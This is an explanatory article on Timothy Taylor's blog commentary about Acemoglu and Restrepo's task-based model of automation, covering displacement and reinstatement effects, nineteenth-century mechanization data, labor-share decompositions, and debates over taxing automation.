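# Timothy Taylor on Acemoglu and Restrepo's Task Framework for Automation and Labor

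## Timothy Taylor and his 2019 post on automation and jobs

Economists often study automation by dividing production into tasks and asking which are done by people and which by machines. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo used one version of this approach in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) to explain why demand for American workers had grown more slowly since the late 1980s than in the decades before. Timothy Taylor, who edits an economics journal and writes a blog for general readers, has returned to their account several times.

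Taylor has been managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* since before its first issue in 1987. In *On the Job for 100 Issues of JEP* (2012), he recalled that the economist Joseph Stiglitz hired him to start it, and he described the work as reading prominent economists closely and asking them questions "until they explain it all to me". His blog, Conversable Economist, takes its name from an essay by David Hume, who wanted to be an ambassador from the learned world to the world of conversation. In *Frequently Asked Questions*, Taylor takes on the same role for economics. He often blogs about articles from his own journal. In August 2026, while recommending one of them, he said that he had no financial conflict of interest, since both the journal and the blog are free, but acknowledged "an intellectual conflict of interest" because he finds what the journal publishes interesting.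 The same conflict applies to his 2019 post on automation, which centers on two articles from the journal and criticizes neither.

A task is one of the separate activities that go into making a good or providing a service, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Technology can remove tasks from a job without removing the job. Taylor (2026), in *Can AI Tools Be Pro-Worker*, uses his own work as an example. The internet let him look up cited articles from his desk instead of walking to the library stacks, so he now checks many more of them, and he is still an editor. By contrast, the 350,000 telephone switchboard operators who worked in the United States in 1950 lost their jobs because machines took over all their tasks.

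Labor demand here means the total wages employers pay. The labor share is the fraction of value added that goes to workers. Value added is what a firm's output sells for minus what the firm paid other firms for materials and services. Labor demand and the labor share can move in opposite directions. For example, if new machines raise a firm's value added from $100 to $150 and its total wages from $60 to $75, labor demand rises by 25 percent while the labor share falls from 60 to 50 percent.

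### The post of May 2019

Taylor opens his post of 6 May 2019 with an imagined conversation between a "concerned person" and a "skeptical person". The concerned person worries that information technology and artificial intelligence threaten a lot of jobs. The skeptic replies that rich countries have had two centuries of dramatic new technology, and that new jobs have appeared as old ones disappeared. The concerned person keeps replying that this time seems different. The skeptic concedes that nobody can prove the future will not be different, but sees clear evidence that technology reshuffles the labor market and no evidence that it causes permanent job loss for the population as a whole. The conversation ends with the two waiting to see what the next decade or two brings.

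Taylor probably sympathized with the skeptic. A month earlier he had called himself "congenitally suspicious" of claims that this time is different. Yet he introduces the two articles as concrete arguments that something *is* different about how current technology interacts with the labor market. These positions are compatible because the skeptic's evidence is about the number of jobs, which can hold up while wages stagnate, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo set out to explain wages and the demand for labor.

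Their framework, in Taylor's summary, has three effects:

- The displacement effect occurs when automation takes over a task that a worker used to do.
- The productivity effect occurs when automation makes production more efficient, which gives people more buying power and so creates jobs in other sectors.
- The reinstatement effect occurs when new technology reorganizes production in a way that gives rise to new tasks for people.

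Taylor's wording is looser than the economists' in two places. He describes the productivity effect as working through other sectors, but higher output can also raise demand for workers in the same industry, in tasks that machines have not taken over. He also presents all three effects as possible results of automation, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo treat the creation of new tasks as a counterweight to it. The second difference matters more, because Taylor's wording might lead a reader to expect each wave of automation to bring new tasks, which the framework does not guarantee.

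Taylor writes that automation's effect on labor is "not predestined to be good, bad, or neutral", and depends on how the displacement, productivity and reinstatement effects combine. He summarizes, without figures, Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 1947–1987 with 1987–2017. In the later period, which he associates with computers and information technology, displacement was larger, productivity grew more slowly and reinstatement was weaker. He sees the stagnant wages of low- and middle-skilled workers as a result. His phrase "lower demand for labor" could suggest that demand fell, but in their own summary, Acemoglu and Restrepo describe slower growth in demand, with the extra displacement concentrated in manufacturing. He also briefly mentions their view that public policy has favored spending on equipment over spending on training.

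### The Hand and Machine Labor study

The second article, *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2019), looks at an earlier wave of mechanization. It analyzes a survey that Congress ordered in 1894 and the US Department of Labor published five years later as *Hand and Machine Labor*. The department's agents looked for pairs of producers who made the same narrowly specified product, one by traditional hand methods and the other with modern machinery. For each pair, they listed every task in order, with the tools, power source, hours, labor cost, and workers' occupations, ages and sex, and recorded which hand task corresponded to which machine task. The survey covered 672 pairs, 626 of them in manufacturing. Carroll Wright, the commissioner in charge, thought the results too complicated for anyone to add up, and economic historians made little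 use of them until they could digitize them.

One entry covers 100 pairs of men's medium-grade laced shoes. A shoemaker working by hand performed 72 tasks, while the factory performed 173, using steam power for 80 of them. The shoemaker spent 54 minutes a pair carving wooden forms for each customer's feet, while the factory bought standard forms from a specialist supplier. The factory also needed people to fire the steam engine, maintain the machines, match finished shoes into pairs and box them for shipping. Shoes are an extreme case, since the average product in the sample took about 12 tasks by hand and 20 by machine.

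Atack and colleagues sorted the tasks by what became of them:

| What happened to the task | Share of hand-labor time | Share of machine-labor time |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 3.0% | – |
| Stayed the same, with or without power | 60.4% | 56.3% |
| One task split into several | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| Several tasks merged into one | 12.1% | 7.0% |
| Several tasks became several others | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| New | – | 15.8% |

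The finding that Taylor quotes comes from the top and bottom rows. The share of working time spent on new tasks in machine production was about five times the share spent on the dropped tasks in hand production. The three historians conclude from this that new tasks had a positive net effect on labor demand, and Taylor calls the period's reinstatement effect "powerful".

The fivefold figure compares shares of very different totals, so it is easy to read too much into it. Machine production cut the time needed to make a given quantity of a product by a factor of seven on average. If a batch took 100 hours by hand, the dropped tasks accounted for 3 of those hours. The machine version took about 14 hours, and new tasks accounted for 15.8 percent of that, or a little over 2 hours. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages across very different products, but it suggests that the new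 tasks did not quite make up for the hours lost on the dropped ones, let alone for the 85 or so hours saved on the remaining tasks. Reading the figure as a measure of reinstatement has a further problem, because both columns divide up labor time and so don't show how work was split between people and machines.

Rising output kept people employed. If each unit needs a seventh of the labor, production has to grow more than sevenfold before total hours rise. Atack and colleagues call the productivity effect "enormous" and point to the vast growth of the manufacturing workforce over the century. The survey cannot confirm the mechanism because its agents collected no data on prices or sales. Still, the productivity effect seems to have done more than new tasks to sustain employment in the nineteenth century, though new tasks helped. Taylor's post mentions both effects, but its long quotation is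 about new tasks, the smaller of the two.

The historians' main disagreement with Acemoglu and Restrepo is over who does the tasks before and after automation. The historians write that in the model these could be the same people, but in the 1890s they were different people. Machine production came with a much finer division of labor, and the median number of tasks per worker fell from two to one. Blacksmiths, who had once made rakes, plows and pots from start to finish, lost that business to specialized factories and either turned to repairs or closed. About a fifth of the new tasks were in supervision, inspection and packing, which a factory needs because no single worker is responsible for the finished product.

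Later work by the same three historians makes this omission look more serious. In *De-skilling*, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2024) classified the occupations of the workers in about 4,400 matched operations. Averaged across operations, skilled manual workers accounted for 43 percent of the time under hand methods and 12 percent under machine methods. Powered machinery explained only about 16 percent of the de-skilling, and the division of labor explained a good deal more. So the change that mattered most to craftsmen was largely organizational, and a model that tracks only whether a person or a machine does each task would miss most of it.

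The size of these contrasts is uncertain. The agents sought out the most advanced factories and the most old-fashioned workshops, and the products were not a random sample. For roughly three-quarters of the hand methods, they had to find and interview people who had once worked that way, including one case of production in 1813. Atack and colleagues think their data probably overstate de-skilling in manufacturing as a whole. The direction of change is better supported. Carollo, Cohen and Huang (2026), in *Revisiting Adam Smith and the Division of Labor*, used separate occupational data and also found that the variety of American occupations grew significantly between 1860 and 1940.

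### Taylor's advice on skills

Taylor ends with a lesson for people choosing what to learn, taken from the historians' closing discussion. They argue that an artisan had to master a whole product and run a small business, while a factory hand in the 1890s needed only one or two tasks and could learn them quickly on the job. For much of the twentieth century, that kind of specialization was worthwhile because the skills were easy to acquire and led to fairly secure, well-paid work. Widespread automation may have changed that. If no job is safe, it may be better to learn "a suite of diverse, relatively uncorrelated skills" as insurance.

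Taylor finds a lot of truth in this when he watches his children's generation enter adulthood. He writes that many people are "still mentally in the 1890s", looking for the one focused skill that will guarantee a good job. He thinks technology is likely to disrupt the tasks in a very wide range of jobs and reward workers who can shift flexibly.

This does not follow from the task framework. The three effects determine how much labor employers want in total, but not whether a given worker should learn one skill or several. The framework does imply that tasks will keep moving between people and machines, so some workers will have to change what they do, but they could move from one narrow specialty to another. Factory workers in the 1890s experienced strong displacement and many new tasks, and by the historians' own account, the right response for them was to specialize.

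The lesson comes from the most speculative page of the historical article. The survey is good evidence that specialization increased in the nineteenth century, but it contains no evidence about whether modern technology reverses that, so the historians hedge with "arguably" and "perhaps". Taylor paraphrases them more firmly, as suggesting that modern technology does not reward extreme division of labor.

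The insurance argument is reasonable but incomplete. If each skill has a one-in-five chance of losing its market during a career, a worker with two unrelated skills has only a one-in-twenty-five chance of losing both. But that worker has split the same years of training between two fields and will probably earn less in each than a specialist would, and if one technology can wipe out both skills at once, the protection largely disappears. Whether breadth is worthwhile depends on how much specialization pays and how closely the risks are linked, and neither article measures these for modern workers.

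More recently, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) argued in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that new kinds of work offset automation partly by creating new fields of human expertise. The Stone Center's summary, *What makes new work different from more work* (2026), attributes the higher wages in new work to scarce, specialized skills, and adds that the premium shrinks as more people acquire them. The workers who get these jobs tend to be younger and better educated, possibly because they learn the necessary skills more easily.

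A task model can be used to study how automation affects individual workers once it includes their skills. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) model each occupation as a bundle of tasks, with each worker better at some than at others. When a machine takes over one task, the others become a larger part of the job. In their projections for language models, office workers who specialize in processing information lose wages, while colleagues in the same occupations who specialize in dealing with customers or coordinating people gain.

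It is also unclear whether jobs will become broader. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theoretical paper, models firms that weigh the cost of paying one worker for many skills against the cost of handing work from one person to the next. When AI does a task and a person only checks the result, a broad job requires less skill, which favors combining tasks. In other cases, the same change removes a reason to combine two tasks in one job.

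Part of the difficulty is that Taylor's "flexibility" covers two things. The historians recommend having several skills at once, but Taylor's own phrase, the ability to shift as jobs are reshaped, could equally describe someone with one deep skill who is good at learning the next. The findings on new work fit the second meaning better, because the pay goes to specialized expertise and then fades, which favors people who can specialize again.

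## Acemoglu and Restrepo's model and the fall in labor's share

The three effects that Taylor describes come from a fairly simple model. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that making a shirt involves designing, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and selling, and that either people or capital (machines and software) can do each task. They arrange the tasks on a scale, with those where people have the greatest advantage over machines at the top. The scale runs from N − 1 to N, so its length is always one. Capital can do every task up to a threshold, I, and only people can do the tasks above it.

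Automation raises I, which moves tasks from people to capital. Creating new tasks raises N, which adds work at the top of the scale, where people have the advantage, while the oldest tasks drop off the bottom. A third kind of technical change makes workers or machines better at everything they already do. Standard models include only this third kind, and Acemoglu and Restrepo find that unrealistic. A welding robot, for example, takes over the welding instead of making welders more productive.

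### Why automation lowers the labor share

The model gives this formula for the share of value added that goes to workers:

labor share = 1 / (1 + ((1 − Γ) / Γ) × ((R / A_K) / (W / A_L))^(1 − σ))

- Γ (gamma) is the task content of production: the share of tasks that labor performs, adjusted for how productive labor and capital are in their respective tasks.
- W is the wage, and R is the rental rate, or what it costs to use a unit of capital.
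- A_L and A_K are the general productivity of labor and of capital, across all the tasks each performs. W / A_L is therefore the cost of a unit of effective labor.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can stand in for another when their relative costs change.

When σ equals 1, the cost term drops out of the formula, and the labor share is N − I, the length of the scale above the threshold. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is at 0.40, so workers receive 60 percent of value added. If automation moves the threshold to 0.46, their share falls to 54 percent. New tasks that raised N by 0.06 would bring it back to 60 percent.

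For other values of σ, the labor share also depends on wages and the cost of capital, which automation changes. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Restrepo rewrite the formula in terms of the amounts of labor and capital. If those amounts stay fixed, a fall in Γ lowers the labor share whatever the value of σ, even after wages and the cost of capital adjust.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's claim that automation "always" reduces the labor share applies to the industry that automates. They say only that it tends to do so in the whole economy, because production can move between industries. In their example, the labor share in American agriculture fell from 33 to 17 percent as horse-powered reapers and harvesters spread between about 1850 and 1870. But economic activity was moving into industry, where the labor share was higher and rose from 47 percent in 1850 to 55 percent by 1890. These figures count only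 wages. Including what farmers and business owners earned from their own work roughly halves the gap in labor intensity between agriculture and the rest of the economy, though the shift still favored labor.

### Why labor demand can go either way

Total wages equal output multiplied by the labor share. (Output here means value added.) Automation raises the first and lowers the second, so the result depends on which changes more. The numbers below are illustrative and continue the example above, with output starting at 100:

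| | Output | Labor share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Small productivity gain | 102 | 54% | 55.1 |
| Break-even | 111.1 | 54% | 60 |
| Large productivity gain | 120 | 54% | 64.8 |

The displacement is the same in the last three rows. In the second row, the economy is richer and employers pay less for labor in total. The model does not determine whether that means lower wages or fewer jobs, which depends on how workers respond to lower pay and how the labor market works.

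Acemoglu and Restrepo call automation that displaces workers without raising productivity much a "so-so technology". They argue that the threat to employment and wages comes from these technologies, not from "brilliant" ones. They reason that automation raises output only by letting firms replace labor with cheaper capital, so a firm saves little if workers were already good at the task relative to their pay, or if the machine is barely adequate. They give the example of automated customer service, which replaced human representatives but which most people consider poor. Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it* adds self-checkout kiosks.

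The model also implies how large the savings must be to break even. When σ equals 1, the logarithm of the factor by which output grows equals the share of tasks automated multiplied by the average logarithm of the ratio of worker cost to machine cost. In the example, firms automate 6 percent of tasks, and output rises to 102 if machines do them about 28 percent more cheaply than workers. To reach the break-even output of 111.1, machines would have to do them for about a sixth of the cost, so a technology that cuts costs considerably could still be so-so by this measure.

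That calculation holds the stock of capital fixed, as the paper's derivations do. The assumption matters because automation makes capital more valuable, which should attract investment. If investment continues until the return on capital is back where it started, output grows further, and with competitive markets and constant returns to scale, any cost saving eventually raises the average wage. The labor share in the example would still be 54 percent, but the wage bill would eventually exceed 60 even with the weak technology. So the case against so-so technologies is strongest in the years before investment adjusts, or for groups of workers whose skills the machines replace.

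The claim about brilliant technologies also needs a qualification, because it compares technologies that take over the same tasks, and a more capable technology may take over many more. If automation cut the labor share from 60 to 20 percent, output would have to triple to keep the wage bill unchanged. A brilliant technology is safer for workers when it improves machines at tasks they already do, because that displaces nobody and, in the model, always raises labor demand.

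A machine that is so-so in one country can be worthwhile in another, because replacing a worker saves more where labor is scarce and wages are high. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation seems to have had better effects on labor in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where the workforce is aging quickly, than in the United States.

Early press coverage blurred the definition of "so-so automation." Axios' *The problem with automation* (2019) used the term for technology that eliminates jobs without creating new tasks, but Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper uses it for automation that raises productivity only slightly. Automation that creates no new tasks can still raise labor demand if it saves enough money.

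### Measuring the effects in the United States

To apply the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo break down growth in the US wage bill per person, using data on 43 industries for 1947–1987 and 61 industries for 1987–2017. They measure the productivity effect as growth in GDP per person. The composition effect covers shifts between industries with high and low labor shares. The substitution effect covers the response of labor shares to changes in the cost of labor and capital, which they calculate by assuming σ is 0.8. They count any remaining change in an industry's labor share as a change in task content.

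They then split this remainder in two. If an industry's labor share fell by more than costs can explain, averaged over five years, they call the drop displacement. If it rose by more than costs can explain, they call the increase reinstatement. Their results, in percent per year, are:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in wage bill per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
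| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first period, displacement and reinstatement almost exactly canceled out, and wages grew in line with the economy. In the second, displacement exceeded reinstatement by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent over the three decades. Manufacturing had the largest shift, with displacement of about 1.1 percent a year. Composition and substitution effects were small in both periods.

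The paper emphasizes tasks, but slow economic growth plays a larger role in its figures. Wage bill growth fell by 1.17 percentage points between the two periods. The productivity effect fell by 0.86 points, almost three-quarters of the total, while the shift in task content accounts for about 0.34. Acemoglu and Restrepo think the two are connected, because new tasks raise productivity and so-so automation adds little to it. This is plausible, but they offer it as one of several ideas "worth considering", and the decomposition does not test it.

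The decomposition also doesn't show whether automation raised or lowered labor demand overall. The displacement figure measures only automation's negative effect. The positive effect is included in GDP growth, and the method can't separate it from other causes of growth.

### What else the remainder might contain

Acemoglu and Restrepo don't observe task content directly. They estimate changes in it as a residual, so anything other than the cost of labor and capital that changes an industry's labor share will look like automation or new tasks. If firms gain the power to charge higher markups, profits make up more of value added and the labor share falls, even if every worker keeps doing the same tasks. The same happens if employers gain more power to hold down wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge both problems and leave them to later work. Offshoring also enters the residual, because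 it moves tasks from American workers to foreign ones.

The split between displacement and reinstatement depends on the stronger assumption that within a five-year period, an industry either automates or creates new tasks, but not both. If automation lowers an industry's labor share by 3 percent while new tasks raise it by 2 percent, the method records displacement of 1 percent and no reinstatement. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore describe their estimates as lower bounds. Measurement error, however, would inflate the estimates, because random falls in the labor share would count as displacement and random rises as reinstatement. They average over five years to limit this. When they use yearly changes, both effects are larger, which could mean that averaging hides real changes or that the yearly data are noisy. Displacement still strengthens and reinstatement still weakens after 1987.

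They also check whether the residual is related to more direct evidence. Industries that adopted more robots had larger shifts against labor, and industries with more new job titles had shifts in its favor. These relationships hold after the economists account for Chinese imports and offshoring. Still, each measure on its own explains only 8 to 18 percent of the variation between industries. Two of the weaker measures, the share of routine jobs and the growth in the number of occupations, are not significant at the usual 5 percent level once the comparison accounts for differences between manufacturing and other industries. All of these checks cover the years after 1987. The claim that displacement sped up also assumes that the residual measures the same thing before 1987, and there is no comparable check for that.

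The best argument for the task interpretation is that the main alternative within the model fits the data badly. If technology had only made workers and machines better at their existing tasks, the observed changes in labor shares would have required productivity growth several times what the United States actually had. That is good evidence that something else was happening, but it doesn't show how much of it was automation and how much was, say, market power.

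### Later evidence on wages and from French firms

Acemoglu and Restrepo turned from total wages to wage inequality in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Econometrica, 2022). They grouped workers by education, age, sex and other characteristics, and estimated each group's exposure to automation from the industries it worked in and the amount of routine work it did. They attributed 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to the relative wage losses of groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

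This supports the displacement effect better than the industry totals do, because markups alone would not obviously hurt routine workers more than their colleagues. But it mostly explains why some workers lost ground relative to others, and is weaker evidence about whether automation reduced demand for labor as a whole. Some of its measures of automation also still start from falling industry labor shares.

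Research on French manufacturing seems to point the other way. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues found in *What Are the Labor and Product Market Effects of Automation?* (2020) that automation increased employment in the plants and firms that adopted it, even among unskilled industrial workers. Sales rose and consumer prices fell, as one would expect if the productivity effect were large.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo also studied French manufacturers, in *Competing with Robots* (2020), and agreed that firms hired more people after adopting robots. But they found that competitors lost jobs and that the overall effect on industry employment was negative. Aghion and colleagues found positive effects for industries too, but only where firms faced international competition, so some of the offsetting losses may have been abroad. The two teams measured automation differently, and their disagreement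 about industries is unresolved. They do agree that a firm's growth after automating is not evidence that automation creates jobs overall, because some of that growth comes from its rivals. Such growth is also consistent with the model's claim about the labor share, since robot adopters in *Competing with Robots* added workers while the share of value added going to labor fell.

### How Taylor's summary differs from the paper

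In Conversable Economist's *Is something different this time about the effect of technology on labor* (2019), Taylor counts reinstatement among the effects of automation. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's paper, reinstatement comes from a separate kind of technical change, the creation of new tasks, which has its own productivity effect. An economy could therefore automate faster while creating fewer new tasks, as Acemoglu and Restrepo think happened after 1987.

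Acemoglu and Restrepo thank Taylor as one of the paper's editors, so he knew it well, and this is probably a simplification rather than a misreading. The simplification is common, and NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019), a summary from the organization that issued the working paper, also says that automation "creates new tasks better suited for humans".

The distinction is harder to draw in practice than in theory, because one invention can both automate tasks and create new ones. Acemoglu gives electrical machinery as an example in an interview that Taylor quoted in a 2023 post on Conversable Economist. Ford's factories needed people to attend to the new machines, along with maintenance, design and engineering staff, so the technology "generated a whole series of new tasks". In the model, such an invention would raise both I and N. Taylor's phrase about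 technology that "reshuffles the production process" describes such cases well.

Even so, in *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson list technologies that automate tasks and technologies that create new ones as separate categories, and consider only the second kind unambiguously good for workers. When Taylor wrote about that work in March 2026, he came closer to the original distinction, contrasting tools that replace workers outright with tools that make them more productive or create new kinds of jobs.

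Taylor describes the productivity effect as working through other sectors, so his account also includes the movement of production between industries, which Acemoglu and Restrepo count separately as the composition effect. That movement helped workers a lot when farming mechanized, but very little after 1987, because manufacturing and the growing service industries had similar labor shares. Readers who know only Taylor's version might therefore expect more help from other sectors in recent decades than Acemoglu and Restrepo find.

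Taylor's largest omission is the fall in labor's share. He says automation's effect on labor could go either way, which is right about labor demand but wrong about labor's share. In the model, that share can only fall in an industry that automates. His 2019 post doesn't mention this fall. His 2020 Conversable Economist post, *Does the US tax code favor automation over jobs*, repeats the three effects and quotes a passage describing automation as a possible contributor to the declining labor share. The claim that automation always lowers the share appears in the 2023 post, in the Acemoglu and Restrepo abstract that Taylor quotes at the end without comment.

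Taylor describes so-so technologies only once in his posts of 2019, 2020, 2023 and March 2026, and he never uses the phrase. In the 2020 post, he contrasts automation that sharply raises productivity with automation that mostly replaces workers "with a real but only modest cost savings for the employer". The second description is a good plain-English definition of a so-so technology. But he uses it to explain a tax proposal and does not mention the paper's more surprising point, that a mediocre machine can be worse for workers than an excellent one doing the same tasks.

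## Whether technology can be steered toward helping workers

If workers' fortunes depend on the balance between automation and new tasks, it matters whether anyone can change that balance. Acemoglu and several co-authors think governments can change it, and have proposed doing so through the tax code and, more recently, AI policy. Taylor discussed the argument in 2020, 2023 and 2026, and was most doubtful in 2023.

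### Taxes on people and machines

Economists who worry about automation usually recommend allowing it and helping the people it hurts through redistribution and training. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, asked instead whether firms automate too much. They estimated that the United States taxed labor at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, depending partly on how much workers value benefits such as health insurance. The rate on software and equipment was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reforms. About half of that decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

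Acemoglu gave an example in MIT News' *3 Questions*. Ten workers at $95,000 each can do a job very well for $950,000, and software can do it adequately for $1 million. Without taxes, a firm would hire the workers. If labor is taxed at 25 percent and capital at 5 percent, the workers cost about $1.19 million and the software $1.05 million, so the firm buys the software. Acemoglu preferred a return to the tax structure of the 1990s, when the rate on equipment was about 15 percent. At that rate, the software in the example would cost $1.15 million, still slightly less than the workers. He acknowledged that the 1990s system also favored capital.

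If taxes on labor and capital were optimal, firms would make the right decisions about automation, and the government would have no reason to interfere. When labor is overtaxed, too few people work, and automation makes this worse. Preventing the least useful automation then adds valuable employment at little cost, because the firm was almost indifferent between the machine and the worker. These are the so-so technologies of the earlier model.

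Acemoglu and colleagues used this model to estimate what different reforms would do, starting from the tax system of the 2010s:

| Reform | Employment | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Labor tax of 18.22% and capital tax of 26.65% (the calculated optimum) | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax of 10.15%, other taxes unchanged | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax of 12.9%, capital tax cut from 10% to 8.39% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

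The automation tax is an extra tax on capital used in tasks where people still have a significant advantage. With the tax at 10.15 percent, firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15 percent. The last row combines this tax with a general cut in capital taxes, because better equipment in tasks that machines already do well raises demand for workers in the remaining tasks.

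Even the full reform would raise welfare by only 0.38 percent, measured in consumption, because people who take jobs give up time they also value. The estimates are also sensitive to details. Acemoglu and colleagues put the employment gain at 5.85 percent in the conference draft, while Brookings' *Does the US tax code favor automation?* (2020), a summary written for the same conference, put it at 6.5 percent.

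The best policy is to tax more lightly whatever shrinks more when taxed, so much depends on how strongly the supply of capital responds to its after-tax return. The published paper assumes that capital and labor respond about equally. Eric Zwick, one of its two discussants, thought most economists would expect capital to respond more, and cited estimates about ten times as large. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best capital tax would be around 10 percent, roughly the actual rate in the 2010s. Acemoglu replied that the best studies support a figure near 0.7, although he called the evidence noisy, and Restrepo said the gains remain at higher values.

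### Could a tax office tell the difference?

Taylor's Conversable Economist post of March 2020 reports the tax rates but not the estimated gains. He reads the proposal as favoring automation that complements workers over automation that mostly replaces them for a modest saving. He points out that economists can simply create a variable for each kind in a model, whereas policymakers would have to tell the two apart in practice. Still, he likes the attempt to stop treating automation as always good or always bad, and calls the distinction "worth investigating".

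His version differs a little from the proposal. Whether the automation tax applies to a machine depends on how much the machine saves. It would not apply to one that replaced every worker on a task at half the cost, even though that machine complements nobody who did the task. This does not make the tax easier to administer, because officials would need to compare the costs of machines and workers for each task.

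The economist Lawrence Katz described the same difficulty in more detail in a comment published with the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues. The tax code can distinguish buildings from equipment and equipment from software, but one piece of software may help workers while another replaces them. Even a single technology can be hard to classify. For example, driverless long-haul trucks might displace drivers for a small saving, or they might make transport so cheap that new markets and short-haul jobs appear. Zwick expected firms to relabel their investments, as they already did to qualify for faster depreciation, and predicted that this would create plenty of work for accountants.

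Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of an automation tax "needs to be rethought", but said that the government could instead reduce the subsidy to capital and cut payroll taxes. This answers most of Taylor's doubt, because the government can bring the tax rates on capital and labor closer together without sorting good automation from bad. However, this approach is less targeted than an automation tax, and Acemoglu told MIT News that large deficits made a payroll tax cut unlikely.

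### Objections from two think tanks

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, rejected the whole approach. Its *How MIT's “Work of the Future” Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) responds to a policy brief by the same three economists and declares that "all automation is good automation". It argues that firms that kept buying machines of little value would lose market share. But in Acemoglu's example, the tax gap gives the firm that buys the software lower costs than a rival that hires people, so competition rewards the wrong choice.

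ITIF also argues that payroll taxes do not raise the cost of labor, because employers pass them on through lower wages. That objection would hold if people worked just as much for less take-home pay. But Acemoglu and colleagues assume that workers supply 0.7 percent more labor when the share of pay they keep rises by 1 percent, so in their model a labor tax reduces employment even if workers bear most of it.

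ITIF's point about spillovers is harder to answer. If one firm's investment in equipment benefits other firms, society may want to tax equipment lightly. James Poterba made a similar point at the Brookings conference but could not put a number on the benefit, and the tax paper does not include it.

In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation cites a study of 17 countries which found that robots raised wages and productivity without changing total hours worked. This counts against the view that automation is generally bad for workers, but the case for reform concerns only the least productive automation, which could be wasteful even if the average robot is not. Watson also says that letting firms deduct equipment immediately treats it the same as wages, which they already deduct. That is true of the firm's own income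 tax, but the gap Acemoglu and colleagues measure between taxes on labor and capital comes largely from income and payroll taxes on workers' earnings.

The weakest part of the tax argument is its direct evidence. Olivier Blanchard complained at the conference that the paper offered little evidence that relative tax rates affect automation. Zwick reviewed studies of faster depreciation and found that investment rose while employment either rose or stayed the same. One study found that firms buying more equipment added skilled workers and shed unskilled ones, which fits the argument better. The tax gap looks real, but estimates of how much bad automation it has caused still come largely from the model.

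Acemoglu debated Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, in November 2020, according to the think tank's *Is the United States Tax System Favoring Excessive Automation?* (2020). Neither side's case has changed much since then. MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) applies the argument that taxes favor automation to AI, and still gives tax rates of 25.5 percent on labor and 5 percent on software and equipment.

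### The 2023 interview and Taylor's three objections

Tax rates affect which machines firms buy. A stronger form of steering would change what people invent, and the tax paper includes a brief argument for that too. Developers capture only part of the value of their inventions, and a country that has favored automation for years may have built up too much expertise in it. Correcting taxes might then not be enough, just as a carbon tax might not be enough when clean energy starts far behind. The government might also have to subsidize the creation of new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues did not estimate how large this effect is.

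Acemoglu made the broader case in David Price's *Daron Acemoglu* (2023), an interview for the Richmond Fed's magazine. Asked how workers should adapt to AI, he objected to treating AI as an avalanche whose direction is already fixed, and wanted to ask first what kind of AI society wants. He said that AI researchers win status by imitating human abilities and get much of their funding from companies such as Google and Microsoft, and that these two influences together create "an amazing bias".

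Acemoglu's main historical example was the electrified factory. At Ford, it created new tasks for workers, whereas the textile machinery of the early Industrial Revolution had destroyed weavers' high wages. The comparison is good evidence that the direction of technology matters to workers, but much weaker evidence that a government can choose that direction, because nothing in Acemoglu's account suggests that anyone steered Ford toward new tasks for workers' sake.

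Acemoglu suggested policies but warned that there was "no silver bullet". He favored regulating how companies develop and use AI, limiting their free collection of data, making room for business models that don't depend on digital advertising, and changing the incentives of researchers and leading firms. He had also signed a call to pause the training of large language models for at least six months. In his Conversable Economist post, Taylor quotes the call for redirection and the passage on Ford, but none of these proposals. He then gives three reasons for doubt.

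Taylor is less optimistic than Acemoglu that economists and other social scientists can predict how a technology will develop and what it will do, or propose ways to redirect it. Acemoglu himself had given some support to this view when he told Price that economists measure technologies poorly, especially AI. The objection is strongest against policies that pick particular technologies, as Katz's truck example suggests, and weaker against equal tax rates, which require no forecast.

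Taylor's second doubt is political. He is "downright skeptical" that the political system could put even a persuasive economic analysis into practice. He gives no examples, but the history of depreciation allowances could be one. Brookings' summary attributes the falling tax on equipment largely to laws passed under three presidents between 2002 and 2017, so by Acemoglu's account, politicians of both parties spent 15 years steering technology the wrong way. This history also shows that politics can influence technology, though Taylor doubts it would do so according to the economists' plan.

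He also expects other countries to keep automating while the United States debates what technology might become. This is a serious problem for a pause or a tax on automation. Katz warned that limiting automation could reduce employment in industries that compete internationally, citing the French evidence that automation raised employment in those industries. Foreign competition is less of a problem for subsidies to technologies that make American workers more productive, since those subsidies need not slow automation.

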